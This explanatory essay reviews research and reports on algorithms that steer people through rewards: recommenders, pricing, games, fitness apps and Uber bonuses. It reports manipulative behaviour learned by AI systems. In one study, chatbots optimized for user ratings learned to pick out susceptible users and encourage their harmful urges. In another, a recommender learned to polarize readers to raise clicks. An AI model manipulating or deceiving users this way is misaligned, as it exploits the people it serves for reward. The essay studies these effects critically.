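In their simulation, a recommender sends a user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Clicks are its reward. It records only how many articles it has sent from each source and how many the user has clicked on. Articles from the opposing side make left-wing and right-wing users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a limit of 75 percent.

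A rough calculation shows how this could increase total clicks. One of the simulated users starts out clicking on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones, so 30 left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks if her rates stayed the same. Suppose eight right-wing articles raised her rate for left-wing articles to 75 percent. Sending those eight first would bring 0.8 clicks, and 22 left-wing articles after them would bring 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

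The recommender learned a strategy of this kind. For roughly the first quarter of the articles, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist ones to test the user's reactions. In the second quarter, it mainly sent left-wing users right-wing articles that they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it sent them left-wing articles, which they had become keener to read. For right-wing users it did the reverse. Centrists could not be polarized in this simulation, so the recommender sent them what they already liked. It used the same three stages on users who were not in its training data.

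The best evidence that the recommender was responding to its own influence is that the strategy disappeared with centrists, whom it could not influence. A simpler recommender, which sent articles at random for the first third and then stuck with the source that had done best, earned similar rewards. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet Q-learning arrived at it every time the researchers retrained the recommender. But the simpler recommender also sent some polarizing articles during its random phase, so the comparison doesn't show how well a recommender would do without any polarization.

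Kasirzadeh and Evans acknowledge that their simulation is far simpler than a real platform. They used basic Q-learning, which is guaranteed to approach the best policy, while large platforms mostly use deep versions without that guarantee. They also assumed, based on studies of social media users, that opposing articles polarize people. If real readers became more moderate instead, this strategy would not work.

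Nobody told their recommender to change anyone's opinion, so their study is more informative than some later ones. *Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) also uses reinforcement learning to steer simulated users, but the reward depends on how close the users' opinions are to one that the researchers chose. It therefore shows how well a learner can manipulate people when told to, but not that a learner would do so in pursuit of clicks.

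### Simulated buyers and chatbot users

*Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Long-term Reference Effects* (Agrawal and Tang, 2024) models customers whose reference point is the average of all past prices. Customers buy more when the current price is below that average and less when it is above. The seller's best or near-best strategy is to start high and cut the price over time, even when customers are loss averse.

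Suppose a shop sells 20 − p items a day at a price of p dollars, plus half an item for every dollar by which p is below the reference price. Charging $10 throughout a long season brings in $100 a day. If the shop instead charges $12 for the first half, it takes in $96 a day once customers are used to that price. If it then cuts the price to $10, it averages about $107 a day over the second half, because $10 now looks like a bargain. Over the whole season, it averages about $101.50 a day.

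Agrawal and Tang's algorithm learns such a policy without being given how strongly customers react to gains and losses. Its average shortfall from the ideal policy shrinks as the season gets longer. But the designers chose to use customers' reference prices and built in how those prices form, so the algorithm had to learn only the strength of the effect.

Designers supplied less in one experiment with language models. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots to get positive ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Some users rated the chatbot well when it encouraged these urges, while others preferred sound advice.

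Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background information and encourage them, while giving the rest appropriate advice. This is the same division of users as in the language app with two targets, except that the chatbot had to infer each user's group from text. The researchers had described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when they left that description out.

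The training began with a model that developers had already trained to be safe, and the only exploration came from the ordinary random variation in its answers. In the settings where all users rewarded bad behaviour, harmful answers still appeared within a few rounds of training. A small amount of exploration can therefore be enough to find harmful behaviour if the learner starts with a wide range of possible behaviour, as a language model does.

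No real people took part, and other language models supplied the ratings. Williams and colleagues accept that most real users would not react as their simulated ones did, but argue that a small susceptible minority is plausible and would be enough for a chatbot to learn manipulation. The chatbots also learned from exchanges of only one or two steps, whereas a weekly target involves many steps. The researchers tried up to ten, but training became too unstable to produce noticeably more harmful behaviour. Their main model had only 8 billion parameters. They expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over longer periods improve.

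## Experiments in which algorithms steered people through rewards

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) also trained a learning system on simulated people, but then tested it on hundreds of real ones. Simulation was necessary because such systems need hundreds of thousands of training steps, far more than volunteers could provide.

They first fitted a neural network to records of people doing a simple task while nobody was trying to influence them. The network goes through a person's choices one at a time and keeps a running summary of them, x. On each trial it updates the summary and uses it to predict the next choice:

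xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here aₜ₋₁ is the person's last choice, rₜ₋₁ is the reward it brought, and oₜ is what the person now sees on the screen. Training adjusts the network until it gives high probabilities to the choices people made. The researchers did not program any particular bias into it, but people's habitual reactions to rewards affect its predictions.

A reinforcement learner, which the researchers call the adversary, then practises on this network. In most of the tasks, the adversary's state includes the summary x. It decides what the simulated person will see or receive next, and it earns reward when the simulated person does what the researchers want. Finally, a real person makes the choices instead, and the network only updates the summary for the adversary.

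### Steering people towards one of two squares

In one task, people clicked a left or right square 100 times. Each click brought either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. The adversary's objective was to get them to click one square, the favoured one, as often as possible.

Before each click, the algorithm had to decide whether each square would carry a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the 100 trials, so it could not steer people towards one square by rewarding only that one. The software enforced this total. If a square had received only 15 rewards by trial 90, it carried one on each of the last ten trials. But people saw only the result for the square they clicked, and an unseen reward on the other square still counted towards its 25.

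The researchers fitted the network to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These 157 people chose the favoured square 70 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if the equal number of rewards had left them indifferent (p < 0.001). The adversary had done better against the network, at 76.4 percent, possibly because the two groups of people differed.

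The researchers watched the adversary play against the network to find out how it did this. In one run, it began by rewarding the favoured square repeatedly. Once the simulated person had settled on that square, the adversary rewarded only some of her clicks, which saved rewards for later. Meanwhile, it used up the other square's rewards on trials when she was unlikely to click there. When she did click the other square, it briefly rewarded the favoured one more often.

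In another run, the simulated person tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back. The adversary put a reward on that square on the next trial, just after the simulated person had left it. A real person in the same position would never have learned that one more click there would have won the reward.

The tactics that work depend on who is choosing. The researchers also trained an adversary against programs that used Q-learning, without telling it how the programs learned. It gave them only a few rewards in the first half and many more towards the end, and they chose the favoured square 73.4 percent of the time. When the researchers swapped the two adversaries, the network fitted to people chose the favoured square only 58.1 percent of the time against the adversary trained on Q-learning programs, and the Q-learning programs chose it 55.2 percent of the time against the one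 trained on that network. A company with a poor model of its users might therefore be less able to steer them, but large platforms have far more data than these researchers did.

### Causing mistakes and gaining trust

Another task tested whether people could hold back a response. They had to press the space bar when they saw one shape, such as an orange circle, and do nothing when they saw another, such as a blue triangle. Of the 350 trials, 90 percent required a press. The adversary earned reward when people made mistakes. It could change only the order of the shapes, and it had no information about how each person was responding.

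The researchers fitted the network to data from 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order, then tested the adversary on 139 others. These people made 11.7 mistakes on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random (p < 0.001). Both averages exclude people who made 32 or more mistakes. The adversary put more of the triangles towards the end, when people in the original data had made more mistakes on them. It still spread them out, and the researchers think that bunching them all at the end would have kept people alert. The effect was small, at about two extra mistakes, but the adversary produced it through timing alone, without reacting to anything people did.

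The last task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could invest some or all of them with a partner. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the partner returned between none and all of the tripled amount. The adversary played the partner. The researchers fitted the network to data from 232 people who had received random repayments. These people generally invested more after a generous repayment.

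The researchers trained two versions of the adversary. The selfish version earned reward for its own winnings, and the fair version lost reward for any gap between its total winnings and the person's. In tests on 209 people, the selfish version won significantly more than a partner making random repayments. In tests on another 155, the fair version ended with a significantly smaller gap than such a partner did.

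The selfish version made large repayments early, especially to people who had invested little. It then cut repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. The fair version also repaid generously at first, when investments were small, because it could equalize the totals only if people invested more. If someone invests 4 units, they keep 16 and the algorithm has only 12, so no repayment can close the gap. If they invest 10, the algorithm can return 10 of its 30 units, leaving both with 20.

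Of the three tasks, the trust game is the most relevant to systems that companies reward for engagement, because nobody told the selfish adversary to mislead anyone. It was rewarded only for money, and it learned to build trust and then take advantage of it. When the reward was for fairness, later repayments were proportional to investments, which is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the exploitation. The game is weaker evidence that the adversary exploited a bias, because any selfish player would repay nothing in the last round, and investors can reasonably invest more with a partner who has been repaying well.

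### A competition between models and intuition

The task with two squares came from a competition that Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning could steer people better than psychological rules of thumb. Entrants had to follow the same rules as Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. They could submit a static schedule, fixed in advance and the same for everyone, or a dynamic program that responded to each person's choices.

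There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible static schedules, too many to test them all on people. A designer can use a model of how people learn to search for a good one or, without a model, might assume that first impressions last and put all the favoured side's rewards at the start and the other side's at the end.

Dan and Loewenstein compared these approaches on simulated Q-learners. The first-impressions schedule got them to choose the favoured side 55 percent of the time, and a schedule optimized for Q-learning got 64 percent. A schedule optimized for a different model of learning got only 53 percent, so optimizing for the wrong model could work less well than using a rule of thumb.

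More than 3,000 people took part in the competition. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that the most successful approach used a quantitative model. According to AlphaGalileo's *Beyond intuition*, the winning schedule relied on a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia, and Exploration). It combines several tendencies, such as repeating the last choice and following a trend in the rewards.

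The best static schedule won by a very small margin. The best schedule based on psychological principles reached roughly 64 percent, and *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of its designers, reports no significant difference between it and the static winner. The winner scored about 65 percent, judging by how far it fell short of the best dynamic programs. People's scores under those programs had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. With a similar spread and 600 people on each schedule, a one-point gap would be only about one standard error. AlphaGalileo describes the CATIE schedule as significantly better than those based on intuition, which may be true of the intuition-based schedules as a group but not of the best one.

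The best entry overall was a dynamic program called RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), which Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Its designers based it on the idea that people might stay with a side because its rewards followed a pattern they could predict. The idea came from informal tests of their static schedules, when colleagues kept saying they had worked out the logic.

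RaCaS starts by rewarding every second click on the favoured side. It then moves to every third, fourth and fifth click, then back to every fourth and finally every third. If someone clicks on the other side, the pattern stops until they commit to the favoured side again. RaCaS places many of the other side's rewards on the same trials as rewards on the favoured side, when a person following the pattern is likely to miss them. It leaves the other side's remaining rewards until the end.

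The 262 people who played against RaCaS chose the favoured side 69.8 percent of the time. They collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they could have expected from clicking at random. Those who put 40 to 60 percent of their clicks on the favoured side collected 28, and the others collected 24.6. People who stuck to the pattern often missed the rewards that had piled up on the other side by the end. They lost only three or four cents, but they were trying to earn as much as they could.

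It is less clear that they liked the pattern itself. About three-quarters of the rewards they collected came from the favoured side, so each click there seemed to bring slightly more reward than a click on the other. Someone who simply preferred the more rewarding side would also have favoured it. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the appeal of a predictable pattern from other explanations, such as a feeling of control or a dislike of risk.

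The lengthening gaps between rewards resemble a moving target, since later rewards take more clicks than early ones. But people could not see how many clicks remained, so the experiment cannot show whether a visible count would have strengthened the pattern's effect or revealed the pattern to them.

RaCaS and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had almost the same effect on people in the same task, at 69.8 and 70 percent. They also used similar tactics, drawing people in with frequent rewards, then making those rewards scarcer and hiding the rewards on the other side. People designed RaCaS's tactics and an algorithm learned the adversary's, but it would be hard to tell them apart from the players' choices alone.

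The similar result also gives some support to Dezfouli and colleagues' finding. Nobody seems to have repeated their three experiments directly, although *Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues) uses two of the tasks to develop a method for detecting this kind of steering.

### Software that sets step goals

These experiments show that an algorithm can steer people by optimizing the timing of rewards, even when it cannot change how many there are. But the tasks were short, people had only cents at stake, and nobody saw a target or a progress bar. Trials of fitness apps last for weeks or months, and in some, software sets a real target.

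In *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals*, Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues (2018) gave 64 university employees an app that showed a step goal each day. In the first week everyone had the same goals, which rose from 3,000 to 6,000 steps. The researchers then randomly assigned 30 people to a fixed goal of 10,000 steps and 34 to goals set by an algorithm.

Each week, the algorithm used a person's past goals and steps to model how she responded to goals. It then chose the next week's goals to maximize her predicted steps. The model allowed for the possibility that meeting a goal today makes someone more likely to meet later ones. Like Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, the algorithm chose its actions using a model of human behaviour, but it had a separate model for each person and could set a target.

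After ten weeks, people whose goals the algorithm set were walking 390 fewer steps a day than in the first week, and people with the fixed goal were walking 1,350 fewer. The difference of 960 steps was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 90 to 1,830. Both groups already had goals in the first week, so the trial doesn't show how much they would have walked without any.

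It also doesn't show how much the learning helped. A fixed goal of 10,000 steps may discourage people who rarely get near it, in which case almost any more realistic goal would do better. One simple rule sets the next goal at the 60th percentile of a person's last ten days, a level the person reached on about four of those days. In an earlier trial that Zhou and colleagues cite, people whose goals followed this rule gained 1,130 more steps a day over six months than people with a goal of 10,000. That trial also offered money for meeting goals, so its result isn't directly comparable with that of Zhou and colleagues.

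*The Walking Interventions Through Texting (WalkIT) Trial* used a similar rule, which raised or lowered each person's goal every day based on their last nine days of data. People wrote these rules in advance, and the software does not learn which goals work best. The rules still create a ratchet like the one in the warehouse, because someone who walks more this week will face higher goals next week.

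Zhou and colleagues tested learned goals against a percentile rule in a simulated weight-loss programme with four counselling sessions. Almost half of the simulated participants lost at least 5 percent of their weight with learned goals, compared with about a quarter under the percentile rule.

Larger trials have used reinforcement learning to choose messages instead of goals. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed 7,711 of them. Each day, the learner chose one of six themes for a message, such as planning or the benefits of exercise, and sent it in the morning or the afternoon. Its reward was

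r = (y − y₀) / y₀

where y is the number of steps in the 24 hours after the message and y₀ is the person's usual number before the trial. If someone who usually took 5,000 steps took 5,500, the reward was 0.1.

After one month, people who received the learner's messages were walking 296 more steps a day than people who received none, and 218 more than people who received messages chosen at random. In the second month, which the researchers had chosen in advance for their main test, they walked 210 more steps a day than people who received no messages, but the difference from random messages was no longer statistically significant. There may have been little more to gain from choosing the theme and time of messages, or people may have become used to them. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* describes another trial in which a learner chose daily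 text messages, this time for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression.

Zhou and colleagues' trial therefore comes closest to testing whether a learning system can find targets that make real people do more. But all the participants had said they wanted to be more active, so extra steps were probably in their interest. To test for a manipulative target, researchers would need a task that people might be better off stopping, such as a late shift of deliveries. They could have a learning system set goals for one group, assign random goals to another, and later ask both groups whether they were glad they had kept going.

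## Difficulty and matchmaking in video games

Companies that run online games can experiment on far more people than researchers can in a fitness trial, and they control more of what happens to each person. They can choose a player's opponent, the difficulty of her next level, and what she sees when she fails. In 2017, engineers at the game publisher Electronic Arts (EA) described ways to optimize the choice of opponent and the difficulty of levels.

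### Pairing players so that fewer leave

Matchmaking systems usually pair players of similar skill, on the theory that people enjoy a close contest. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017) instead proposes choosing pairings so that as few players as possible churn, meaning stop playing for a set period. In a popular EA game, the share of players who stopped for a week after a match varied with their last three results. In the table, W is a win, L a loss and D a draw, with the latest result last.

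| Last three results | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| LLW, DLW, LDW or DDD | 2.6–2.7% |
| WWW | 3.7% |
| DLL, LWL or LDL | 4.6–4.7% |
| WWL | 4.9% |
| LLL | 5.1% |

When a player who has just lost twice meets one who has just won twice, the company keeps more players if the first player wins. Her churn risk is then about 2.6 percent and her opponent's is 4.9 percent, or 7.5 percent in total. If she loses, the risks are 5.1 and 3.7 percent, or 8.8 percent in total. Winning lowers her risk by 2.5 points but would lower her opponent's by only 1.2.

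The system controls only who plays whom, so it uses the players' skill ratings to predict the chance of each result and weights the summed churn by those chances. If the player on two losses has a 70 percent chance of winning, the expected total is 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 8.8, or 7.9 percent, ignoring draws. If her chance is 30 percent, the total is 8.4 percent. The system does this for every possible pair in the waiting pool and picks the set of pairings with the lowest overall total. It therefore tends to give easier opponents to players who are likely to leave and harder ones to players who have been winning.

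Fair matches minimize churn only in special cases. If churn depended only on the result of the next match, fair matches would be the best choice when two players who draw have a lower combined risk of leaving than a winner and a loser, and the worst choice when that risk is higher.

Chen and colleagues tested the system in a simulation, using skill levels and churn risks estimated from 36.9 million real matches. In pools of 200 to 500 players, it kept an average of 0.7 percent more players after each match than pairing by skill did. In a pool of 500, that meant 261 players instead of 259. In a pool of 100, it kept slightly fewer than pairing by skill did.

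The paper extrapolates the gain to 15 percent over 20 matches (1.007²⁰ ≈ 1.15). But the simulation drew new players for every round, so no simulated player played 20 matches. It also used the same churn model to choose the pairings and to decide which simulated players left. The test therefore could not show whether real players would behave as the model predicted.

Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes a related experiment in a real game, where software placed players likely to be keen in already active groups. Rounds played rose by 12 percent and revenue per new user by 3 percent, but the less active groups became even less active. As in EA's simulation, players the company wanted to keep benefited at the expense of others.

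The version that Chen and colleagues tested predicts only whether a match will end in a win, a loss or a draw, so it could not target narrow defeats. However, they say that a company could replace churn with another objective, such as playing time "or even spending". If players tended to buy better equipment after losing, a system that maximized spending might arrange losses.

### Choosing how hard the next level is

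Dynamic difficulty adjustment changes a game's difficulty for each player based on their behaviour. Designers have often done this by making a level easier once a player seems frustrated. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2017) instead calculates the difficulty that will get a player to play the most rounds over the whole game.

Their model records which level a player is on and how many times she has tried it. The number of rounds she can expect to play from that point is

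R = 1 + w(1 − c₁)R₁ + (1 − w)(1 − c₂)R₂

Here w is her chance of winning this round, c₁ is the chance that she quits after winning, and c₂ is the chance that she quits after losing. R₁ is the number of rounds she can expect to play if she moves up a level, and R₂ is the number if she retries this one.

Suppose players who continue after a win play 40 more rounds on average (R₁), and players who continue after a loss play 41 (R₂) because they still have this level to pass. If 2 percent of players quit after winning and 3 percent after losing, a win leads to 0.98 × 40 = 39.2 more rounds on average and a loss to 0.97 × 41 = 39.8, so software that maximizes rounds played should make the level as hard as it can. If 10 percent quit after losing, a loss leads to only 36.9 more rounds, and the software should make the level as easy as it can. An intermediate difficulty is never better than the better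 of these two extremes, because the expected number of further rounds, R, changes linearly with the chance of winning, w.

The same objective can therefore lead the software to help a player or hold her back. On the last level, holding her back always serves the objective better, since a player who wins has no more rounds to play.

Xue and colleagues applied this to a mobile game in which players line up three or more matching pieces. Each level had 100 possible starting boards, and on one level players won 75 percent of the time with the easiest board and 15 percent with the hardest. The researchers varied the starting board partly because players could not see the change. They argue that if the game visibly lowered a level's goal, players would feel less accomplished when they passed it.

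In a live randomized test, the software increased the number of rounds played by 4.4 to 7.9 percent and playing time by 4.4 to 9.0 percent. It had no significant effect on revenue, possibly because the players it kept rarely spend money. Xue and colleagues don't report how often the software chose hard boards, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from making levels easier.

The test is good evidence that the method affects behaviour and that a company chose to use it. It is less clear that an algorithm learned the method. People chose the objective and the hidden boards, and the software did not find its policy by trial and error. But nobody wrote the rule for when to make a level hard or easy; the software calculated it from players' past behaviour.

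### Easier puzzles for players who were losing interest

Another company tested a simpler rule in a free puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. In *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*, Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) tracked more than 300,000 of the game's players over 12 weeks. Players can spend coins on "extras" that make a level easier, and they buy more coins with real money once their free ones run out. From level 40 onwards, there is also a "gate" every 20 levels, where players must either wait five days or pay about $1 to continue.

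The company expected people to spend more when the game was harder. Players were indeed more likely to spend money on harder levels (a correlation of 0.55), but those levels also lost a larger share of the players who reached them (a correlation of 0.88).

Players could enter the experiment if they had passed level 20 and had played fewer than 20 rounds in the past week. The company randomly assigned about 42 percent of them to easier puzzles. Every midnight, software counted the rounds each of these players had played in the last seven days and set the next day's difficulty. Players who had played just under 20 rounds became 20 percent more likely to find matching colours side by side. For those who had played five or fewer, the increase was up to 100 percent.

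The table gives the results for the first day, when the comparison between the two groups is cleanest.

| Outcome | Usual difficulty | Easier puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Played again within two weeks | 74.3% | 76.3% |
| Chance of using extras in a given round | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Chance of spending real money in a given round | 0.13% | 0.13% |
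| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 people | 5.7 | 6.9 |

Within a given round, players with easier puzzles used fewer extras and coins, as the company would have expected. They were no less likely to spend real money, and their total spending rose because they played more rounds. They were also more likely to pay when they reached a gate. After 30 days, they had played on one more day and completed ten more rounds than the other group.

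Ascarza and colleagues estimate that this brought in an extra 7 or 8 cents per player, using industry averages for advertising revenue. About 79 percent of the extra revenue came from purchases and 21 percent from advertising. Columbia Business School's summary of the study mistakenly reports these shares as increases in purchases and advertising revenue.

Letting people win more often was therefore more profitable in this game than keeping them just short of winning. A system that controlled the boards and was rewarded for retention or revenue would have earned more reward by following this policy. The game's players were also 14 percent more likely to take a break after failing a level than after passing one for the first time.

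The experiment had no group that was given narrow defeats more often, so near misses might have been even more profitable. It also covered only people who had not been playing much. Keen players may want a challenge and find an easier game boring. The company's staff wrote the rule, so the experiment does not show that an algorithm would find it.

Players who had passed more levels that day were more likely to pay at a gate, so a run of easy wins may have made the wait harder to accept. The effect of easier puzzles on purchases was also 55 percent larger for players who were one standard deviation farther than average from the next gate, although one might expect from the goal gradient alone that players close to the gate would respond most. The researchers think that those farther away responded more because they could make more progress before anything stopped them.

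### Is secret help manipulation?

Making a level easier moves the target closer, and in both live tests the players could not see the change. The companies had an incentive to influence them and intended to do so. A player may think her run of wins shows that she is improving, and pay $1 at the gate partly for that reason. But players want to win, and choosing a suitable level of challenge is a normal part of game design, much as a piano teacher might give a discouraged pupil an easier piece.

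Whether the easier puzzles were manipulative therefore depends mainly on whether they were against the player's interest. Ascarza and colleagues measured playing and spending, but not whether people were glad to have played more. Only about 4 percent of players spend money on the game, so most gave up only time. Players who had made a purchase early in the game are more of a concern, because easier puzzles raised their spending more than twice as much as they raised the average player's.

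People who wanted to stop are the most troubling case. The rule gave the most help to players who had played five rounds or fewer in the past week. Many of them were probably bored or busy, but some may have been trying to quit, and they came back to find the game unusually easy to win. For these players, secretly making the game easier could be manipulation in the full sense, even though it made each round more pleasant.

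A company could test how much the secrecy matters by telling half the players about the easier boards. If those players played as much as the others, the effect would not depend on deceiving players about their skill. If Xue and colleagues are right about accomplishment, the informed players would probably play less.

### Near wins in Candy Crush and a cycling game

When a Candy Crush player runs out of moves with two pieces of jelly left, the game displays the message "You only needed 2 more jellies". A player who was far from passing the level sees only that she is out of moves. The message is accurate, but the player who nearly passed has to restart the level, so it doesn't show how much she has left to do. Still, the game involves some skill, so coming close may be a better sign for her next attempt than two cherries are for the next spin of a slot machine.

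In *The Candy Crush Sweet Tooth* (2016), Larche, Musielak and Dixon had experienced players play up to nine rounds on levels slightly below their best. They counted a loss as a near miss if the game's message put the player within three moves of passing. Players found near misses more frustrating than ordinary losses and reported a stronger urge to continue after near misses (p = 0.05). That urge was not significantly stronger than after a win, though, and players took about 1.9 seconds to move on after either kind of loss.

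The researchers did not measure whether anyone played longer or bought anything. They suggest that a player who runs out of lives after a near miss may be more willing to pay to continue, but they had removed the waiting periods from the game, so they could not test this.

Finserås, Krossbakken and colleagues (2019), in *Near Miss in a Video Game*, found no near-miss effect on the urge to continue. They had 40 students race against four computer-controlled cyclists in a secretly rigged game. Each student lost once by half a second and once by about ten seconds, and won once by each margin. On a ten-point scale, the urge to continue averaged 3.9 after the narrow loss and 4.2 after the heavy one, a difference that was not significant.

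The two results do not necessarily conflict. The effect in Larche and colleagues' study was about 0.26 standard deviations, roughly half the size that Finserås and colleagues designed their study to detect. Their students also had little time to become invested in the game, whereas the Candy Crush players had all passed level 70 on their own. But the cycling game shows how easily software could arrange close finishes. The objects players picked up seemed to affect their speed but could not change the result, and nobody in the pilot tests noticed.

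Close finishes can also be common without any rigging. *Statistical Modelling of Level Difficulty in Puzzle Games* (2021) excludes attempts in which players used boosters, because boosters often inflate the number of attempts that end within two moves of the limit. Players who have almost run out of moves may use a booster to turn a narrow failure into a narrow success, much as some marathon runners speed up to finish just under four hours. A large number of close finishes is therefore weak evidence that software arranged them.

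### What companies have patented

In 2017 Activision, another large publisher, received a US patent on matchmaking designed to encourage purchases. In one example, the system matches a new player with an expert who uses a weapon the newcomer might want. If the newcomer buys it, the system can then put him in a match where that weapon works especially well, so that he feels good about the purchase. Chen and colleagues' matchmaker might behave similarly if its objective were spending. Activision said at the time that its researchers had filed the patent as exploratory work and that none of its games used it.

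Activision's patent is good evidence that people there had thought about using matchmaking to sell things. It does not show that the company ever matched players this way, because a company can patent an invention without building it.

EA has patented ways of adjusting difficulty. *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters within a video game* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2022) describes software that predicts how long someone will keep playing and adjusts the game in ways that "may not be detectable" by users. One version uses a win rate calculated to keep the player's engagement above a threshold. Another changes the number from which the game generates a level, a method that also appears in a 2019 EA patent, according to Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*.

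Xue and colleagues' live test shows that EA used hidden difficulty adjustment on real players. The test changed starting boards in the way the 2022 patent describes, and the patent lists Xue and all four co-authors among its inventors. EA's matchmaking proposal has no similar test to support it. Chen and colleagues report only a simulation, and the difficulty patents don't show how EA pairs its players.

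## Reports of receding targets in driver bonuses and shopping discounts

A driver who misses a bonus can lose a noticeable part of a week's pay, whereas most players risk only time when a game secretly changes its difficulty. Uber drivers have complained that rides become scarce just before they earn a bonus, and users of the Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo that a discount stalls just before a product becomes free. A Shanghai court ruled partly in a user's favour over Pinduoduo's promotion, but the complaint about Uber remains unproven.

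### How a late last ride could pay

Uber calls its target bonus a Quest. According to Uber's *How Quest works* (2022), eligible drivers choose a tier before the period begins, and most trips count as one towards the goal. The app shows drivers their progress. Uber's *Driver Promotions* gives the example of an extra $100 for 30 trips over three days, or $150 for 45 trips over four days. A driver who stops at 29 trips gets none of the $100. Offers differ between drivers. Dubal describes bonuses of $50 to $200 for 100 rides in a week, and some drivers get no offer.

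The app can accurately show how many trips a driver has left before a bonus without showing how long they will take. A driver with one trip to go may be five minutes from the bonus or an hour from it, depending on when the app next offers her a ride. Uber decides which driver to offer each ride, so it could delay her bonus without changing the number of trips left.

Uber could gain from a delay before a driver earns her bonus, because she has less reason to stay online once she has it. While she stays online, riders have another car nearby. Her waiting time costs the company little, because even California's guaranteed minimum pay for drivers does not cover it.

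The driver may also give up, which saves Uber the bonus. Suppose two drivers are equally close to a rider. One has done 95 of the 96 trips she needs for a $100 bonus, and the other has done 40. If passing over the first driver creates a 5 percent chance that she goes home without finishing, it saves Uber an average of $5.

These motives conflict, since a driver who goes home is no longer available. Both appear in accounts of the driver who waited 45 minutes for his 96th ride, whom Dubal calls Domingo. In her article, he suspects that it was cheaper to give the ride to someone else and that the delay was meant to make him give up. In her essay *The House Always Wins*, he is sure that the app was keeping him in the pool of available drivers. A learning system might settle on longer delays to make drivers quit than to keep them hoping.

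Either policy could also backfire. A driver who keeps missing bonuses may stop trying for them, much as the worker in Ely and Szydlowski's model will not start if he expects the payer to mislead him. A system that counted only this week's savings would not account for that effect.

### What drivers report

Dubal spent several years interviewing and observing drivers. Between 2020 and 2022, her interviews and notes recorded 28 complaints from drivers that rides slowed down as they got close to a bonus, repeatedly from people who had driven for more than six months. A driver called Melissa told her that "the rides start trickling in more slowly". Another driver, Domingo, had planned to buy that week's groceries with his $100 bonus.

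These accounts are good evidence of what drivers experience and suspect, but they can't establish how common the problem is. Dubal studied workers who were organizing for better conditions, and there is no total to compare the 28 mentions with. We would also need to know how often drivers got their last ride promptly. Dubal's notes of the conversation with Domingo date from 20 May 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced demand for rides, so long waits would have been unusually common if the night he described was recent.

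A larger survey has a similar weakness. In 2025, PowerSwitch Action and Gig Workers Rising, two groups that campaign for workers, surveyed 2,552 Uber drivers across the United States. A third said the app slowed down ride offers as they approached a bonus. The drivers had responded to Facebook advertisements, San Francisco Public Press reports. To take part, they had to have driven at least ten hours a week for the previous three months and to answer questions that tested their knowledge of the job.

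Unhappy drivers may have been more likely to respond. Uber called the sample unrepresentative and said it did not adequately account for part-timers, who Uber says are the majority of its drivers. Even a representative survey would measure only how many drivers believe that rides slow down, not whether rides actually do.

Drivers also told Dubal about surges, the temporary fare increases that attract drivers to busy areas. One driver, Derrick, said the app would show airport fares at three times the base rate when no flights were coming in, and that the surge would vanish once the waiting area filled up. If a surge responds to a shortage of drivers, it should end when enough of them arrive. A surge with no flights is harder to explain, but Derrick may not have known about all the demand nearby.

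Dubal cites two management scientists, Harish Guda and Upender Subramanian, who have proposed that platforms misreport demand to steer drivers. Their proposal isn't evidence that Uber adopted the idea.

### Uber's reply

Uber responded to a draft of Dubal's article in 2023. Business Insider's *Companies like Uber and Amazon use AI to pay people different wages* (2023) quotes a statement from Uber that a driver's race, ethnicity, "Quest promotion status, acceptance rate, total earnings, or prior trip history", among other factors, "are not considered in calculating fares". Michigan Public (2023) quotes a similar statement about fares.

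This does not answer Domingo's complaint, which was about how the app chooses drivers, known as dispatch, and not about the fare. Uber could ignore bonuses when it sets fares and still take them into account when it offers rides.

Uber's *Algorithmic Transparency Report* (2026) describes dispatch more fully. The system considers which drivers are online, how far away they are, what vehicle they drive and any special requirements, such as an airport queue. It tries to maximize the number of trips across the whole area, and weighs whether a match will reduce waiting and empty driving. Uber does not list bonus status among these factors, but does not rule it out. The company says it uses reinforcement learning, among other methods, to develop features and policies, but does not say that a learned policy responds to drivers' bonuses.

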